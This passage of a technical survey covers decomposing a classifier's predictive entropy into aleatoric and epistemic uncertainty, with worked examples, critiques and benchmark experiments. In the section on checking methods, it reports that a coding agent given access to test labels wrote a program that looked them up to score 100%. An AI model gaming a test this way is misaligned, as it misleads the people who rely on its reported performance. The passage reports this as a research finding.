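Researchers who want to recover the lost distinction need the candidate distributions themselves as well as their average. In an ensemble, the members serve as the candidates. Write qₘ for the prediction of member m, M for the number of members and q̄ for their average. Then

H(q̄) = −Σᵢ q̄ᵢ log q̄ᵢ

= (1/M) Σₘ (−Σᵢ qₘᵢ log q̄ᵢ)

= (1/M) Σₘ H(qₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(qₘ‖q̄)

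The second line replaces the first q̄ᵢ with the average it stands for. The expression in brackets is then the expected log loss of the averaged prediction if member m is the truth. The third line splits that loss into an entropy and a divergence, as in the analysis of wrong probabilities. So

predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Researchers commonly interpret expected entropy, the average entropy of the members' predictions, as aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is the average divergence of the members from their joint prediction. It is also the average number of bits you would learn about the label by finding out which member is true. Because mutual information is symmetric, it also equals the average number of bits you would learn about which member is true by seeing one label.

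Take an ensemble whose two members give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit, and each member has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The divergence of the first member from the average is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 bits, and by symmetry the second member's is the same. If both members instead give (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is zero. For second-order distributions over a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum:

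| Candidates | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Two members at (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin known to be fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin of unknown bias | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither part of predictive entropy can be negative, so mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. If an ensemble's predictive entropy is 0.1 bits, its members' disagreement, as measured by mutual information, is at most 0.1 bits. But high predictive entropy doesn't imply disagreement, since the members can agree completely even when it is 1 bit.

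Disagreement between members is still only a proxy for lack of knowledge. If the true distribution is (0.1, 0.9) and both members predict (0.99, 0.01), the mutual information is zero, even though the ensemble is badly wrong about the probabilities and more data could correct it. The split is also limited by the size of the ensemble. Wimmer and colleagues note that the compute needed to train neural networks usually keeps ensembles to between five and ten members. Such a small sample of the plausible predictions can miss unusual ones.

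### Why a single network offers no split

A single softmax network gives only one distribution per input. Setting M = 1 in the formula makes the expected entropy equal to the predictive entropy, so the mutual information is zero for every input, including one unlike anything in the training data. This zero results from having only one distribution, so it is not evidence that the network's probabilities match the true ones.

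Some work nevertheless classes all of a single network's entropy as aleatoric. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) start from the reversed log loss that Alamri and colleagues use, which is the entropy of the prediction, H(q), plus its divergence from the truth, KL(q‖p*). They call the entropy aleatoric and the divergence epistemic. They acknowledge that this changes the meaning of "aleatoric", which here refers to the uncertainty that arises from predicting with the chosen model and need not be a property of the true label distribution.

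The claim then holds by definition, but it fails under the usual definition of aleatoric uncertainty. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) shows why with the example of a model that predicts from X-ray scans whether a broken bone will need a cast. For one group of scans, the model gives a probability of 50%. Those scans may all be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. Either way, half the patients end up with a cast, so the 50% prediction is calibrated, and its entropy is 1 bit. In the second case, however, the true distribution for each scan has zero entropy, so none of that 1 bit is aleatoric in the usual sense.

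If a network's initial scores are all close to zero, its predictions before training are nearly uniform and its entropy is close to log K, even on a task where the input always determines the label. Training then lowers the entropy, so most of it must have come from lack of knowledge. Entropy can also understate aleatoric uncertainty. An overconfident network that gives (0.99, 0.01) for a fair coin has an entropy of 0.08 bits, when the true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit. A single network's entropy is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

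The uncertainty measures in the 2024 paper's framework depend on which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the unknown truth, so the same total can be divided differently between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For an ensemble with members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), if the averaged model both makes the prediction and stands in for the truth, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If each member makes the prediction in turn and the average still stands in for the truth, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic.

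### Objections to the split

Wimmer and colleagues make the strongest criticism of the split. They accept the algebra but doubt that the two parts measure what researchers say they measure. They list properties that sensible measures of uncertainty should have and check whether the entropy-based measures have them, mostly for binary labels.

Wimmer and colleagues first criticize the split for the coin of unknown bias. With a uniform distribution over the bias, it gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Statisticians often use the uniform distribution to represent complete ignorance, so one would expect nearly all the uncertainty to be epistemic. The epistemic part, mutual information, is low because many of the candidate biases lie close to the average, and each of those adds little to it. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for the coin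 that is either two-headed or two-tailed, although an observer who has narrowed the candidates down to two clearly knows something. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between candidates rather than ignorance.

They also object that mutual information depends on where the candidates lie as well as how far apart they are. Suppose one observer knows only that θ is between 0.3 and 0.7, and another only that it is between 0.45 and 0.85. The ranges are equally wide, so the observers seem equally well informed, but the paper reports mutual information of 0.04 bits for the first and 0.08 for the second. Direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043, a much smaller gap, but location does matter, because moving the range to between 0.6 and 1 raises the mutual information to 0.07. This dependence on location is a fault only if epistemic uncertainty should depend on width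 alone. Log loss penalizes confusing a probability of 0.01 with one of 0.05 more than confusing 0.49 with 0.53, so a measure based on it ought to give more weight to differences near 0 and 1.

They seem to be mistaken in claiming that mutual information breaks the rule that epistemic uncertainty should grow when the candidates spread out around an unchanged average. The entropy curve bends downwards everywhere, so spreading the candidates in this way always lowers their expected entropy. Predictive entropy stays the same, so mutual information must rise. Their example also moves the average, from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the rule.

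The supposedly aleatoric part has a more serious problem. Before the first toss of a coin of unknown bias, expected entropy is 0.72 bits whatever the coin is like, but the true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it has two heads. After the million balanced tosses in Popper's example, expected entropy rises to almost exactly 1 bit. The coin's randomness can't have changed, so the rise reflects what the observer has learned. Wimmer and colleagues write that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value and can't be separated from the learner's state of knowledge. They also report this problem in experiments on images.

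They then question whether total uncertainty should be the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic parts. For a learner with no data, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum. If the two maxima are equal and the total is the sum of its parts, aleatoric uncertainty must be zero. But the coin may be fair, in which case its aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit. For ideal measures, total minus epistemic uncertainty could at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. As data came in, the total would fall towards that true value and the difference would rise towards it.

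Predictive entropy and mutual information avoid this contradiction only because mutual information isn't at its maximum when learning starts from a uniform distribution, a behaviour that Wimmer and colleagues criticise. Another way to avoid the contradiction is to drop the common scale. They cite a measure by Hüllermeier and colleagues for sets of probability distributions, in which epistemic uncertainty can be twice as large as aleatoric uncertainty.

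Sets of distributions also address a doubt about the uniform distribution. The same uniform second-order distribution describes an observer who knows nothing about a coin and one who knows that it came from a factory that makes coins of every bias in equal numbers. The figure of 0.72 bits is a meaningful average over the factory's coins, but it is unclear what it averages over for the ignorant observer. The uniform distribution also commits her to claims she has no evidence for, such as a probability of exactly one in five that θ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Joyce argued in 2005 that evidence this unspecific doesn't justify a single precise distribution, and that a set of them represents her beliefs better.

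The split between expected entropy and mutual information changes noticeably with the starting distribution. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for a coin about which nothing is known, puts more weight near 0 and 1. It gives 0.56 bits of expected entropy and 0.44 bits of mutual information, while the predictive entropy is still 1 bit.

### Estimates of what more data would do

Bickford Smith and colleagues respond by changing the question. They ask how much of today's predictive entropy would remain after the model had learned from unlimited further data. What would remain is irreducible, and the rest is reducible:

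reducible entropy = entropy now − expected entropy after unlimited data

Expected entropy is then an estimate of the irreducible amount, and mutual information is an estimate of the reducible amount. If unlimited data would single out one candidate, and the model updates its weighting of the candidates by Bayes' rule, these estimates minimize expected squared error under that weighting. As with predictive entropy as an estimate of the model's own log loss, their accuracy depends on how good the weighting is.

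This interpretation makes the figures of 0.72 and 0.28 bits much less odd. After many tosses, the observer's predictive entropy would approach 0.47 bits for a coin with θ = 0.9, 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a two-headed one. Averaged over every θ from 0 to 1, the final entropy is 0.72 bits. An observer who starts from the uniform distribution therefore expects most coins to stay fairly unpredictable however often she tosses them, even if she knows nothing about the coin in her hand. She expects her predictive entropy to fall by 0.28 bits, and a small expected fall doesn't imply that she already knows much.

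For any particular coin the forecast can be far off. If the coin has two heads, the entropy will fall by 1 bit instead of 0.28. The entropy can also rise. Suppose an ensemble has members at 0.85 and 0.95 and the coin is fair. The predictive entropy starts at 0.47 bits and will rise to 1 bit if further training corrects the members. It rises even though the mutual information of the original ensemble was positive, as it always is when members disagree. The knowledge reading cannot account for this case, where a model's entropy is low because it lacks knowledge, and learning makes its predictions less certain.

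Reducible entropy also depends on more than the model's current predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that it has no definite value until one specifies the loss, the learning method and how data will be collected. For example, a wildlife classifier that gives 50/50 probabilities for a night photograph might improve a great deal with more night photographs but not at all with more daytime ones, even though its current predictive distribution is the same in both cases. A learning method that can't represent the right answer may also leave entropy that a better method would remove.

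Mutual information has a second use that depends less on the distant future. It equals the expected amount of information that one more label would give about the candidates, so researchers use it to choose which example to label next. It peaks for the two-headed-or-two-tailed coin because a single toss shows which coin it is, whereas one toss of a coin of unknown bias gives an average of only 0.28 bits about θ. Measuring how much remains to be learned about θ itself requires a different quantity.

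### Other ways to measure disagreement

Other researchers keep the second-order distribution but replace the formulas. In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to using the average in place of the truth. Mutual information measures how far each candidate is from the average, but the average may not be a candidate. The observer of the magician's coin is certain that θ isn't 0.5, yet mutual information compares both candidates with 0.5.

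Their alternative averages the divergence KL(qₘ‖qₙ) over every ordered pair of candidates, including each candidate paired with itself. For two candidates that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the divergence between them is 2.54 bits in either direction. Half of the pairs match a candidate with itself and have zero divergence, so the average is 1.27 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for mutual information. Expected entropy is still the aleatoric part, so the new total is 1.74 bits, which is more than the 1-bit maximum for the entropy of a two-valued label.

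The pairwise measure can distinguish cases that have nearly the same values under the ordinary split. An ensemble with members (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) has an expected entropy of 0.72 bits and a mutual information of 0.28 bits. The coin of unknown bias has the same values to two decimals, although the observer with the ensemble is weighing two definite opinions and the observer with the coin has none. The pairwise measure is 0.60 bits for the ensemble and 0.72 bits for the coin.

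For the two-headed-or-two-tailed coin, it is infinite. Wimmer and colleagues would presumably count this as a fault, but Schweighofer and colleagues defend it. They describe a machine with one button that always lights the same lamp, either red or green, and an observer who has never pressed it. In their view, predictive uncertainty depends on how much the possible models' predictions differ, not on how many models there are, and here the predictions could hardly differ more. The two groups therefore disagree about what "epistemic" should mean. The uniform distribution should score highest if the word refers to ignorance of θ, but the two-headed-or-two-tailed coin should if it refers to how wrong the next prediction might be through lack of knowledge.

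The pairwise measure is infinite whenever one member gives zero probability to a label that another member gives a positive probability, which makes it awkward to use in practice. It also leaves expected entropy unchanged, so it doesn't answer the objection that the aleatoric part changes as the observer learns.

A third proposal, which the 2024 framework paper credits to Yusuf Sale and co-workers, treats each label as its own yes-or-no question. They gave one version based on entropy and another based on variance. In the variance version, the epistemic part for a label is the variance of its probability θ across the candidates, and the aleatoric part is the average of θ(1 − θ). The total is 0.25 for each of the three coins. For the fair coin, all of it is aleatoric. For the coin of unknown bias, 0.17 is aleatoric and 0.08 is epistemic. For the magician's coin, all of it is epistemic.

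Variance answers the objection about location because it depends only on how far the candidates are from their mean. The observer who places θ between 0.3 and 0.7 and the one who places it between 0.45 and 0.85 both get an epistemic part of 0.013. Separate values for each label are also useful when there are many labels. If two members give (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for cat, dog and wolf, the epistemic part is zero for cat and 0.12 for each of the others, which shows that the members disagree only about dog and wolf. But the magician's coin still scores highest, and the numbers still depend on the quality of the candidates and their weights.

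### Tying the split to real labels

All these measures can be computed without true labels, so none of them is guaranteed to match reality. Bayesian methods do have such a guarantee in principle. If the model can represent the true distribution and the computation is exact, the second-order distribution converges to the true distribution as data accumulate. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the first condition is very hard to check and the second is often impossible to meet, and they propose a condition that can be tested.

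Ordinary calibration compares predicted probabilities with label frequencies. A model is higher-order calibrated if each second-order distribution it predicts matches the distribution of true label distributions among the inputs that receive that prediction. In the X-ray example, suppose a higher-order calibrated model gives the same prediction for a group of scans. If all the scans are ambiguous, it puts all its weight on 50%. If half clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, it puts half its weight on 100% and half on 0%.

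Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the expected entropy for an input then equals the average true entropy of the inputs in its group, and the mutual information equals the average divergence of their true distributions from the group's mean. This follows because both quantities depend only on the second-order distribution, and by assumption the predicted one matches the real one. In this account, ignorance means grouping together inputs whose true distributions differ. A model that could tell the scans apart would have smaller, more uniform groups and less mutual information.

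Ordinary training data can't show whether a model meets the condition. If no scan occurs twice and each comes with one label, the group yields about half "cast" and half "no cast" whether its scans are ambiguous or clear. Two independent labels for each scan, perhaps from two doctors, are enough to tell these cases apart:

| Scans in the group | Both labels "cast" | Labels differ | Both labels "no cast" |
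|---|---|---|---|
| All truly ambiguous | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half clearly "cast", half clearly "no cast" | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| True probabilities uniform from 0 to 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

For a scan whose true probability of "cast" is p, two independent labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Brier entropy, a measure of spread equal to 4p(1 − p), is 0 for a certain label and 1 for a 50/50 one. It is especially easy to estimate because its average over a group is exactly twice the rate at which pairs of labels differ. The three groups in the table have averages of 1, 0 and 0.67.

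Estimating average Shannon entropy takes more than two labels per input, because pairs of labels don't determine it. If half the scans in one group have a true probability of about 0.21 and half about 0.79, two labels for the same scan differ a third of the time. The same is true in a second group whose true probabilities are uniform from 0 to 1. The average Shannon entropy is 0.74 bits in the first group and 0.72 in the second. The difference is small in this example, but detecting it would take more labels for each scan. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a finite number of labels per input is enough for any chosen accuracy, and that the number grows as the permitted error shrinks.

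Their method can also provide this split for a single network, which lacks it otherwise. It sorts inputs into groups by the network's ordinary predictions, collects several labels for each of a sample of inputs in every group, and records the label frequencies for each sampled input. A group's set of frequencies then serves as the second-order distribution for every input in that group. The method needs no ensemble because the repeated labels provide the information about ignorance.

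The guarantee applies to group averages. If a group contains both ambiguous and clear scans, the expected entropy is right on average but may be wrong for each scan. An accurate aleatoric estimate also doesn't imply accurate predictions. Ahdritz and colleagues describe a task in which each input has only one possible label, and a predictor that always assigns probability 1 to a single label, though often the wrong one. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is zero, which is correct. The predictor isn't higher-order calibrated, but comparing average entropies alone wouldn't show this.

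Repeated labels aren't always available. Several doctors can read the same scan, but a patient's illness has only one outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues argue that this limit is inherent, because with one label per input and a model that can't tell the inputs apart, chance and ignorance produce identical data. Even when experts can supply more labels, the theorem applies only if their opinions are independent draws from the true label distribution. The result also covers only inputs from the population that supplied the labels, not unfamiliar ones. Ahdritz and colleagues leave the detection of unfamiliar inputs as an open question.

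## Experiments in which the uncertainty is known or controlled

An ordinary test set can't show whether a classifier's entropy is justified, because it has only one label for each input. Suppose a classifier gives a patient a 70% probability of influenza, and the patient turns out to have it. The true probability could have been 0.7, 0.99 or 0.3. Pooling all the patients who received the same prediction tests calibration, but it can't distinguish a group of ambiguous cases from a mixture of clear ones. Average log loss doesn't help either, since a loss of 0.5 bits could come from a perfect classifier on a task whose labels have 0.5 bits of inherent randomness, or from a poor classifier on a task whose labels have none.

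Researchers can avoid this problem by building the task themselves. They then either know the true label distribution of every input or can vary one source of uncertainty at a time and see which measures change.

### A benchmark with exact probabilities

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the complete rules of several simulated worlds, including one about peer review and one about credit risk. In the peer-review world, each submission is rated at one of three levels on eight quality factors, such as novelty, technical validity and writing clarity. A formula turns the levels into a score, using weights that depend on whether the work is theoretical, empirical or applied. It then adds a random whole number from −5 to 5, which is zero 72% of the time, to represent variation between reviewing committees. The committee accepts the submission if the total is at least 11.5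 and there is no serious validity flaw. In the credit-risk world, a company defaults when its resources plus a random adjustment fall below its obligations.

A classifier reads only a short memo that describes some of the factors in fixed phrases. The memo never includes the adjustment. Many hidden states can therefore lead to the same memo, and some may end in acceptance and others in rejection. Because Dai and colleagues chose the probability of every state, they can calculate the true probability by addition:

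P(accept | memo) = (total probability of the states that fit the memo and end in acceptance) / (total probability of all states that fit the memo)

One of the published memos describes a theoretical submission with a sound argument, strong evidence and clear writing, but incremental novelty and narrow interest. Its factors give a score of 12.0, so the committee accepts it unless the adjustment is negative. The adjustment is negative 14% of the time, so the true probability of acceptance is 0.86 and the true entropy is 0.58 bits.

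Each task has three versions, each leaving more out of the memo than the one before. The entropy column gives the average entropy of the true label distributions, which the paper calls conditional label entropy.

| Task | Factors missing from the memo | Bayes error | Average true entropy (bits) | Bayes error with no random adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | 3.4% | 0.165 | 0% |
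| Peer review | Novelty | 9.1% | 0.280 | 7.5% |
| Peer review | Novelty, technical validity | 10.9% | 0.361 | 9.2% |
| Credit risk | None | 2.6% | 0.132 | 0% |
| Credit risk | Cash buffer | 10.8% | 0.305 | 9.9% |
| Credit risk | Cash buffer, loan repayments due soon | 16.7% | 0.538 | 15.8% |

A perfect classifier's predictive entropy would average the true entropy in the table. On the hardest credit-risk task that is 0.538 bits, and training could lower it only by making the predicted probabilities less accurate. Average entropy still cannot replace the error rate. Peer review with two factors missing and credit risk with one missing have almost the same Bayes error (10.9% and 10.8%), but their average entropies are 0.361 and 0.305 bits.

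### Chance depends on the information in the input

Without the random adjustment, a memo that covers all eight factors determines the outcome, so the Bayes error is zero. Leaving novelty out of the memo raises the Bayes error to 7.5%, although the submissions and the acceptance rule are unchanged.

For example, removing the adjustment from the published memo and lowering its clarity rating from 3.9 out of 5 to 3.0 gives a score of 10.9 if the novelty is incremental, 12.6 if it is substantial and 14.3 if it is major. Anyone who reads the novelty level can work out the outcome, so the entropy is 0. If the memo leaves novelty out, there is a 48% chance that the novelty is incremental, so the probability of acceptance is 0.52 and the entropy is almost exactly 1 bit.

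Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore relative to the input. Training on more memos that don't mention novelty wouldn't sharpen this prediction, but whoever writes the memos could remove the whole bit of uncertainty by adding one phrase. Even the random adjustment is a number in the simulation that the memo leaves out. The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen drew the distinction in this practical way in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), classing an uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, and as aleatory otherwise.

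Leaving out a fact raises entropy on average, but not for every input. With the adjustment restored and the original clarity rating, the published submission has a 0.86 probability of acceptance. Removing the novelty phrase from the memo raises the probability to 0.93, because just over half of the submissions that fit the shorter memo are more novel than this one. Entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.38 bits, so the correct prediction becomes more confident even though it uses less information.

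### A calibrated predictor that ignores its input

Committees in the simulation accept 24.1% of submissions. A predictor that assigns every memo a 24.1% chance of acceptance is calibrated, and its predictive entropy is always 0.80 bits. Its best guess is always "reject", which is wrong 24.1% of the time. When the memo covers all eight factors, a perfect classifier's entropy averages 0.165 bits, and its best guess is wrong 3.4% of the time.

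Dai and colleagues point out that the extra log loss of such a predictor equals the information the memo carries about the outcome, which is 0.80 − 0.165, or about 0.63 bits. In this case, the entropy mostly reflects missing knowledge, since a better model would remove most of it.

The default rate in the credit-risk world is 21.1%, so a constant predictor that always predicts this rate has an entropy of 0.74 bits on all three versions of the task. A perfect classifier would lower the average entropy by 0.61 bits when no factor is missing from the memo, but by only 0.21 bits when two are. The constant predictor's entropy is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much a better model would help.

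The constant predictor is also a useful baseline for real systems. Dai and colleagues gave two models peer-review memos without novelty and measured the divergence of their probabilities from the true ones. Always answering 24.1% would score about 0.36 nats, where lower is better. As the number of labelled examples in the input rose from zero to 50, Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that outputs a probability directly, improved from 0.248 to 0.203 nats. Over the same range, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Luna went from 0.199 to 0.411 nats, which is worse than the constant predictor. Luna's results varied a lot between repetitions and tasks, so this may not be a general pattern.

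### Checking the methods used on ordinary data

Researchers can also use exact probabilities to test the methods they rely on when the probabilities are unknown. Ahdritz and colleagues proposed collecting several labels for each input to tell chance from ignorance. Dai and colleagues could draw any number of labels for the same memo and compare the result with the true probabilities.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on 1,000 memos and used its predicted probabilities to sort memos into ten groups. For each of 2,000 further memos, they drew between 1 and 50 labels and recorded how the label frequencies varied within each group. With few labels per memo, the recorded frequencies closely matched what that number of labels should produce, but they were far from the true probabilities. They moved closer to the true probabilities as the number of labels grew.

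For example, in a group where every memo has a true probability of 0.5, two labels agree half the time, so half the memos have a frequency of 0 or 1 and look perfectly predictable. Treating these frequencies as probabilities would give an average entropy of 0.5 bits, when the true figure is 1 bit. With ten labels per memo, the average would be 0.92 bits. Two labels per memo are still enough to estimate Brier entropy.

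Methods that use one label per input also had problems. Two standard nearest-neighbour estimates of the Bayes error often gave ranges entirely above the true value, even with 4,000 cases. Because of sampling noise, an estimate of calibration error across subgroups was positive even for the exact probabilities, whose true error is zero. A researcher with such data could easily overestimate how much error is unavoidable, or conclude that a perfect model is miscalibrated.

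A test set with one label per example can reward the wrong behaviour. Dai and colleagues let a coding agent see the test labels while it wrote a program to predict defaults. One program looked up those labels and scored 100%. When the researchers scored its decisions against the true probabilities instead, its expected accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.5% for the best possible classifier.

### Varying the amount of data

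Wimmer and colleagues could control how much data the models had, how noisy it was and how familiar the test images were, although they didn't have exact probabilities for their images. They used handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs in ten categories from CIFAR-10. They compared ensembles of ten networks with the Laplace approximation, which trains one network, fits a bell-shaped distribution around its weights and draws ten sets of weights from it. They scaled all entropies so that the maximum is 1.

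Extra training data doesn't change the test images. If expected entropy measured aleatoric uncertainty correctly, it shouldn't fall as the training set grows. The CIFAR-10 ensemble gave these averages:

| Share of training set used | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

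Expected entropy, the part of predictive entropy treated as aleatoric, fell from 0.71 to 0.05 with more training data, so most of the initial value must have reflected lack of knowledge. This fall accounted for about four-fifths of the total drop in predictive entropy. Mutual information, the part treated as epistemic, even rose when the training set doubled from 1% to 2%.

Expected entropy also fell for the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 and for the ensemble on MNIST, where it started at only 0.03. The exception was the Laplace approximation on MNIST, for which mutual information fell from 0.77 to 0.07 and expected entropy never rose above 0.07. This result is close to what the usual interpretation predicts.

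Total predictive entropy fell with more data in all four cases, which supports interpreting it as a lack of knowledge on these datasets. Most of their images have one clear label, so high entropy early in training can reflect little else. The problem is using expected entropy to estimate how much of the predictive entropy more data could remove.

### Varying noise and familiarity

Wimmer and colleagues then shrank the images. At 10% resolution, a handwritten digit is only 3 × 3 pixels, so different digits can look the same. Here are the results for MNIST:

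| Resolution | Ensemble: expected entropy | Ensemble: mutual information | Laplace: expected entropy | Laplace: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

In the ensemble's estimates, nearly all the uncertainty came from chance, while in the Laplace approximation's a large part came from lack of knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues had expected some increase in epistemic uncertainty and regard the ensemble's very low figures as a weakness. But those figures could be correct. Shrinking an image removes information, so the true label distribution spreads out, and a large training set may be enough to learn the label probabilities for nine-pixel images. Without the true probabilities, nobody can tell which method was closer. Still, the same digits at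 the same resolution gave a mutual information of 0.01 with the ensemble and 0.31 with the Laplace approximation, so the figure depends heavily on how one produces the candidate predictions.

In another test, the true entropy is easier to work out. Wimmer and colleagues took a dataset with four labels and randomly changed the labels of up to 75% of its cases. At 75%, the true entropy is at least 94% of the maximum, even for cases that originally had a clear label. But the expected entropy of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, stayed moderate. It also fell considerably when the trees could grow deeper, although accuracy barely changed. For an ensemble of small neural networks, mutual information stayed close to zero at every noise level.

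They also trained models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on rectangles increasingly close to square, predicting that the aleatoric part would rise. The ensemble roughly followed this prediction, whereas the Laplace approximation put most of the increase in the epistemic part. The Laplace result is arguably closer to the usual definition. The label depends only on which side is longer, so someone who knew the true label distribution would be certain that a rectangle 20 pixels high and 19 wide is tall.

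Finally, they showed the models irregular polygons, which belong to neither category. Predictive entropy rose with both methods, as it should if it is to help detect unfamiliar images. But the Laplace approximation's total was about five times the ensemble's, and the two methods again split the increase differently.

### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar images

A rise in entropy on unfamiliar images is useful only if familiar images don't have equally high entropy. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, noticed that standard test collections could hide this problem because they contain few ambiguous images. They created Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of artificial digits with several plausible labels, and mixed it with ordinary MNIST digits. They trained networks on the mixture and tested them on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes.

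Ambiguous digits had high entropy and clear digits had low entropy, as they should. The clothes had entropies ranging from low to high, overlapping with both kinds of digit. An entropy threshold that flagged most of the clothes would therefore also have flagged many ambiguous digits, even though the network had seen plenty of ambiguous digits in training.

It isn't obvious what entropy a digit classifier should give a picture of a coat. Aleatoric uncertainty concerns how often each label occurs for an input, and those frequencies don't exist for a coat if coats never occur among the digits. The network still outputs ten probabilities that sum to 1, but there is no true label distribution for them to match.

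To spot the clothes, Mukhoti and colleagues used feature density. Features are the internal numbers a network computes from an image before it computes its scores. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each label's training images, then measured the density of these distributions at a new image's features. In a network designed to keep different images apart in feature space, the densities of digits and clothes did not overlap. They did overlap in two older designs, because those networks mapped some clothes to the same features as digits. Density couldn't separate ambiguous digits from clear ones, so they used it to judge whether an image was familiar, and used entropy to judge whether a familiar image was ambiguous.

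They also tested the knowledge reading fairly directly. If high entropy means that the model lacks knowledge, labelling the highest-entropy images should teach it the most. Starting from 20 labelled digits, they repeatedly added the five images with the highest scores and retrained the model. When all the available images were ordinary digits, these were the numbers of labels needed to reach 90% accuracy:

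| Score used to choose images | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 245 |
| Predictive entropy of an ensemble | 185 |
| Mutual information of an ensemble | 155 |
| Low feature density | 160 |

They then made 60 ambiguous digits available for every ordinary one. Choosing images by a single network's entropy never got accuracy above about 50%, whereas choosing by low feature density reached 70% with 240 labels. Mutual information also did better than the ensemble's predictive entropy. Choosing by high entropy kept picking ambiguous digits, whose labels are partly random and so teach the model little. Few real datasets are likely to be this ambiguous, but the test shows that entropy can be a very poor measure of what a model doesn't know when many familiar inputs have no single right label.

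Mukhoti and colleagues also found that entropy stayed roughly constant as they trained on larger portions of the mixed digits, while density rose. They took this to confirm that entropy captures aleatoric uncertainty and density captures epistemic uncertainty. But entropy fell steeply in the CIFAR-10 results of Wimmer and colleagues, which limits how far this finding generalises. Digits are easy to learn, and the MNIST ensemble already had low entropy with 1% of the training data. Entropy may have stayed constant in the mixed-digit experiment because the networks learned the label probabilities early, so the remaining entropy mostly reflected real ambiguity.

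### Why entropy often works on standard collections

Predictive entropy often separates familiar from unfamiliar images well on standard test collections. Mukhoti and colleagues explain this by splitting predictive entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If researchers already know that aleatoric uncertainty is low for every image, predictive entropy is a good measure of the epistemic part. In one of their tests, which used networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images was 0.977 for an ensemble's predictive entropy and 0.972 for its mutual information.

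The entropy of a single network did somewhat worse, at 0.944. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a single network's entropy can't be consistent when an ensemble's mutual information is a good guide. Suppose an ensemble gives two images the same predictive entropy, but its members disagree more about one of them. Predictive entropy is expected entropy plus mutual information, so the disputed image must have lower expected entropy, and at least one member must give it lower entropy than the other image.

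The earlier pair of ensembles shows this. If two members give (0.98, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.98) for an unfamiliar image and both give (0.5, 0.5) for an ambiguous one, each member's entropy is 0.14 bits on the unfamiliar image and 1 bit on the ambiguous one. Either member alone therefore ranks the two images in the wrong order.

Results also depend on which unfamiliar images researchers choose. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-O contains images from outside its categories, selected to be hard for classifiers to recognise as unfamiliar. On this pair, the entropy of a single network had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance. An ensemble's predictive entropy did no better, while mutual information reached 0.55 and feature density 0.59. These low scores don't represent typical performance, because the images were chosen to fool classifiers, but a score of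 0.98 on house numbers doesn't guarantee a similar score on other unfamiliar images.

### Confidence far from the training data

A common network design can produce very low entropy on inputs that are nothing like its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero.

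Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, each label's score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. Now take any input and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. The scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there, because the number of regions is finite and a straight line can't leave one of them and come back. From then on, the score of label i is

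zᵢ = α × sᵢ + aᵢ

where sᵢ and aᵢ are constants. If one label has a larger s than all the others, its lead grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the top probability approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0.

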